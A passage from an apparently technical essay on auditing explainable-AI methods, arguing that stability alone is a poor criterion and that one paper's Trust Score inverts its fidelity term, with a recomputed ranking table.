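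The reply follows from the position Ghorbani and colleagues took in 2019, that an unstable explanation may itself be evidence of an unstable model. A brittle shortcut is the kind of mechanism that might be active for one input and not for a similar one, so an auditor who accepts only stable explanations would throw out the findings that matter most. Some evidence from inside networks supports this. Gorton and Lewis found that images perturbed by a strong attack activated 351 SAE features on average in the last stage of ResNet18, against 126 for clean images. But the attack was designed to change the prediction, so this doesn't show what happens when the predicted label stays the same. The judge study, as its title indicates, uses circuits to explain why a model's ratings vary with the format of the question, so there too the output changes along with the internals.

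Lee and colleagues' reproducibility covers two cases, and separating them resolves much of this disagreement. If someone reruns a method on the same model and the same input and gets a different answer, the model can't be responsible, so the demand for stability is plainly justified. If the input changes a little, the reply is plausible, but its defenders need to make a prediction of their own. If every unstable explanation counted as a discovery about the model, no explanation could ever be wrong. A defender who says that the model switched from region P to region Q has to predict removal results like those in the last row of the pathology table. For SAE features, the equivalent test is to switch off the newly active ones and see whether the output changes. An unstable explanation that passes such a test is a finding about the model. Without the test, an auditor can't tell whether the instability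 comes from the model or the method.

### A score that adds stability to fidelity

Some proposals reduce the audit to a single number. The reliability index of Sengupta and colleagues measures only stability, so a constant explanation gets the top score of 1. Gradient times input scored only 0.21 in one of their tests of stability over time, but a model that used those attributions to choose features explained 87% of the variation in the outcome, while the constant explanation was no help.

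Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, try to repair this by adding a second term. They audited models that predict malnutrition levels in the regions of Madagascar from 83 indicators, such as rainfall and rice production. Their Trust Score for an input is

$$T(x)=\alpha R(x)+\beta F(x),\qquad \alpha+\beta=1$$

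with both weights at 0.5 by default. $R$ is one minus the average divergence between the explanation and its versions under random noise, each scaled to sum to one. $F$ replaces the top $k$ features with their averages, giving $x_{\setminus F_k}$, and averages the following over several values of $k$:

$$F_k(x)=1-\frac{|f(x)-f(x_{\setminus F_k})|}{|f(x)|+\epsilon}$$

The description says that a value near 1 means removing the top features noticeably shifts the prediction. The formula does the opposite. If the prediction is 0.9 and removal lowers it to 0.1, $F_k$ is 0.11, and if removal changes nothing, $F_k$ is 1. The published numbers follow the formula, since they mostly fall as more features go. So the score rewards explanations for naming features the model can do without. Reversing the fidelity term, by using $1-F$, shows how much this matters (the averages and the last column are arithmetic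 from the published values):

| Model and method | Stability | Fidelity as published | Trust Score | Score with fidelity reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, SHAP | 0.902 | 0.798 | 0.850 | 0.552 |
| Neural network, LIME | 0.738 | 0.885 | 0.812 | 0.427 |
| XGBoost, SHAP | 0.978 | 0.620 | 0.799 | 0.679 |
| Random forest, LIME | 0.700 | 0.813 | 0.756 | 0.443 |
| Neural network, SHAP | 0.694 | 0.764 | 0.729 | 0.465 |
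| XGBoost, LIME | 0.658 | 0.621 | 0.640 | 0.518 |

Random forests and XGBoost both combine many decision trees. The neural network with LIME drops from second place to last. XGBoost with SHAP rises from third to first, although its SHAP values were all zero for some inputs. Ralinirina and colleagues handled the zeros by adding a tiny constant to every feature, so an all-zero explanation became one that gives every feature equal weight. If the noisy copies of an input also get all zeros, its explanation then counts as perfectly stable. This pair had the highest stability score of the six, and the zeros were noticed only because they broke the calculation.

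XGBoost's fidelity is also about 0.62 whether 3 or 82 features are removed. Ralinirina and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence. It would also happen if one or two features determined the whole prediction and both methods ranked them in the top three. The explanations would then be good, but the total can't distinguish this case from overconfidence.

Even if the fidelity term were correct, adding it to the stability term would lose information. A score of 0.8 could come from perfect stability and a fidelity of 0.6, or the reverse, and these cases need different fixes. A constant explanation always gets 0.5 from the stability term, even if it has nothing to do with the model. Multiplying the terms would instead give an explanation with no fidelity a score of zero. Multiplying wouldn't help when the model really switches between features, because $R$, like the 2018 formula, has no term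 for change in the model.

Ralinirina and colleagues suggest giving stability more weight when the audience is non-technical staff. With a stability weight of $\alpha=0.8$, an explanation that is the same for every region of Madagascar would score at least 0.8, and those staff are the least likely to notice that it contains nothing specific to their region.
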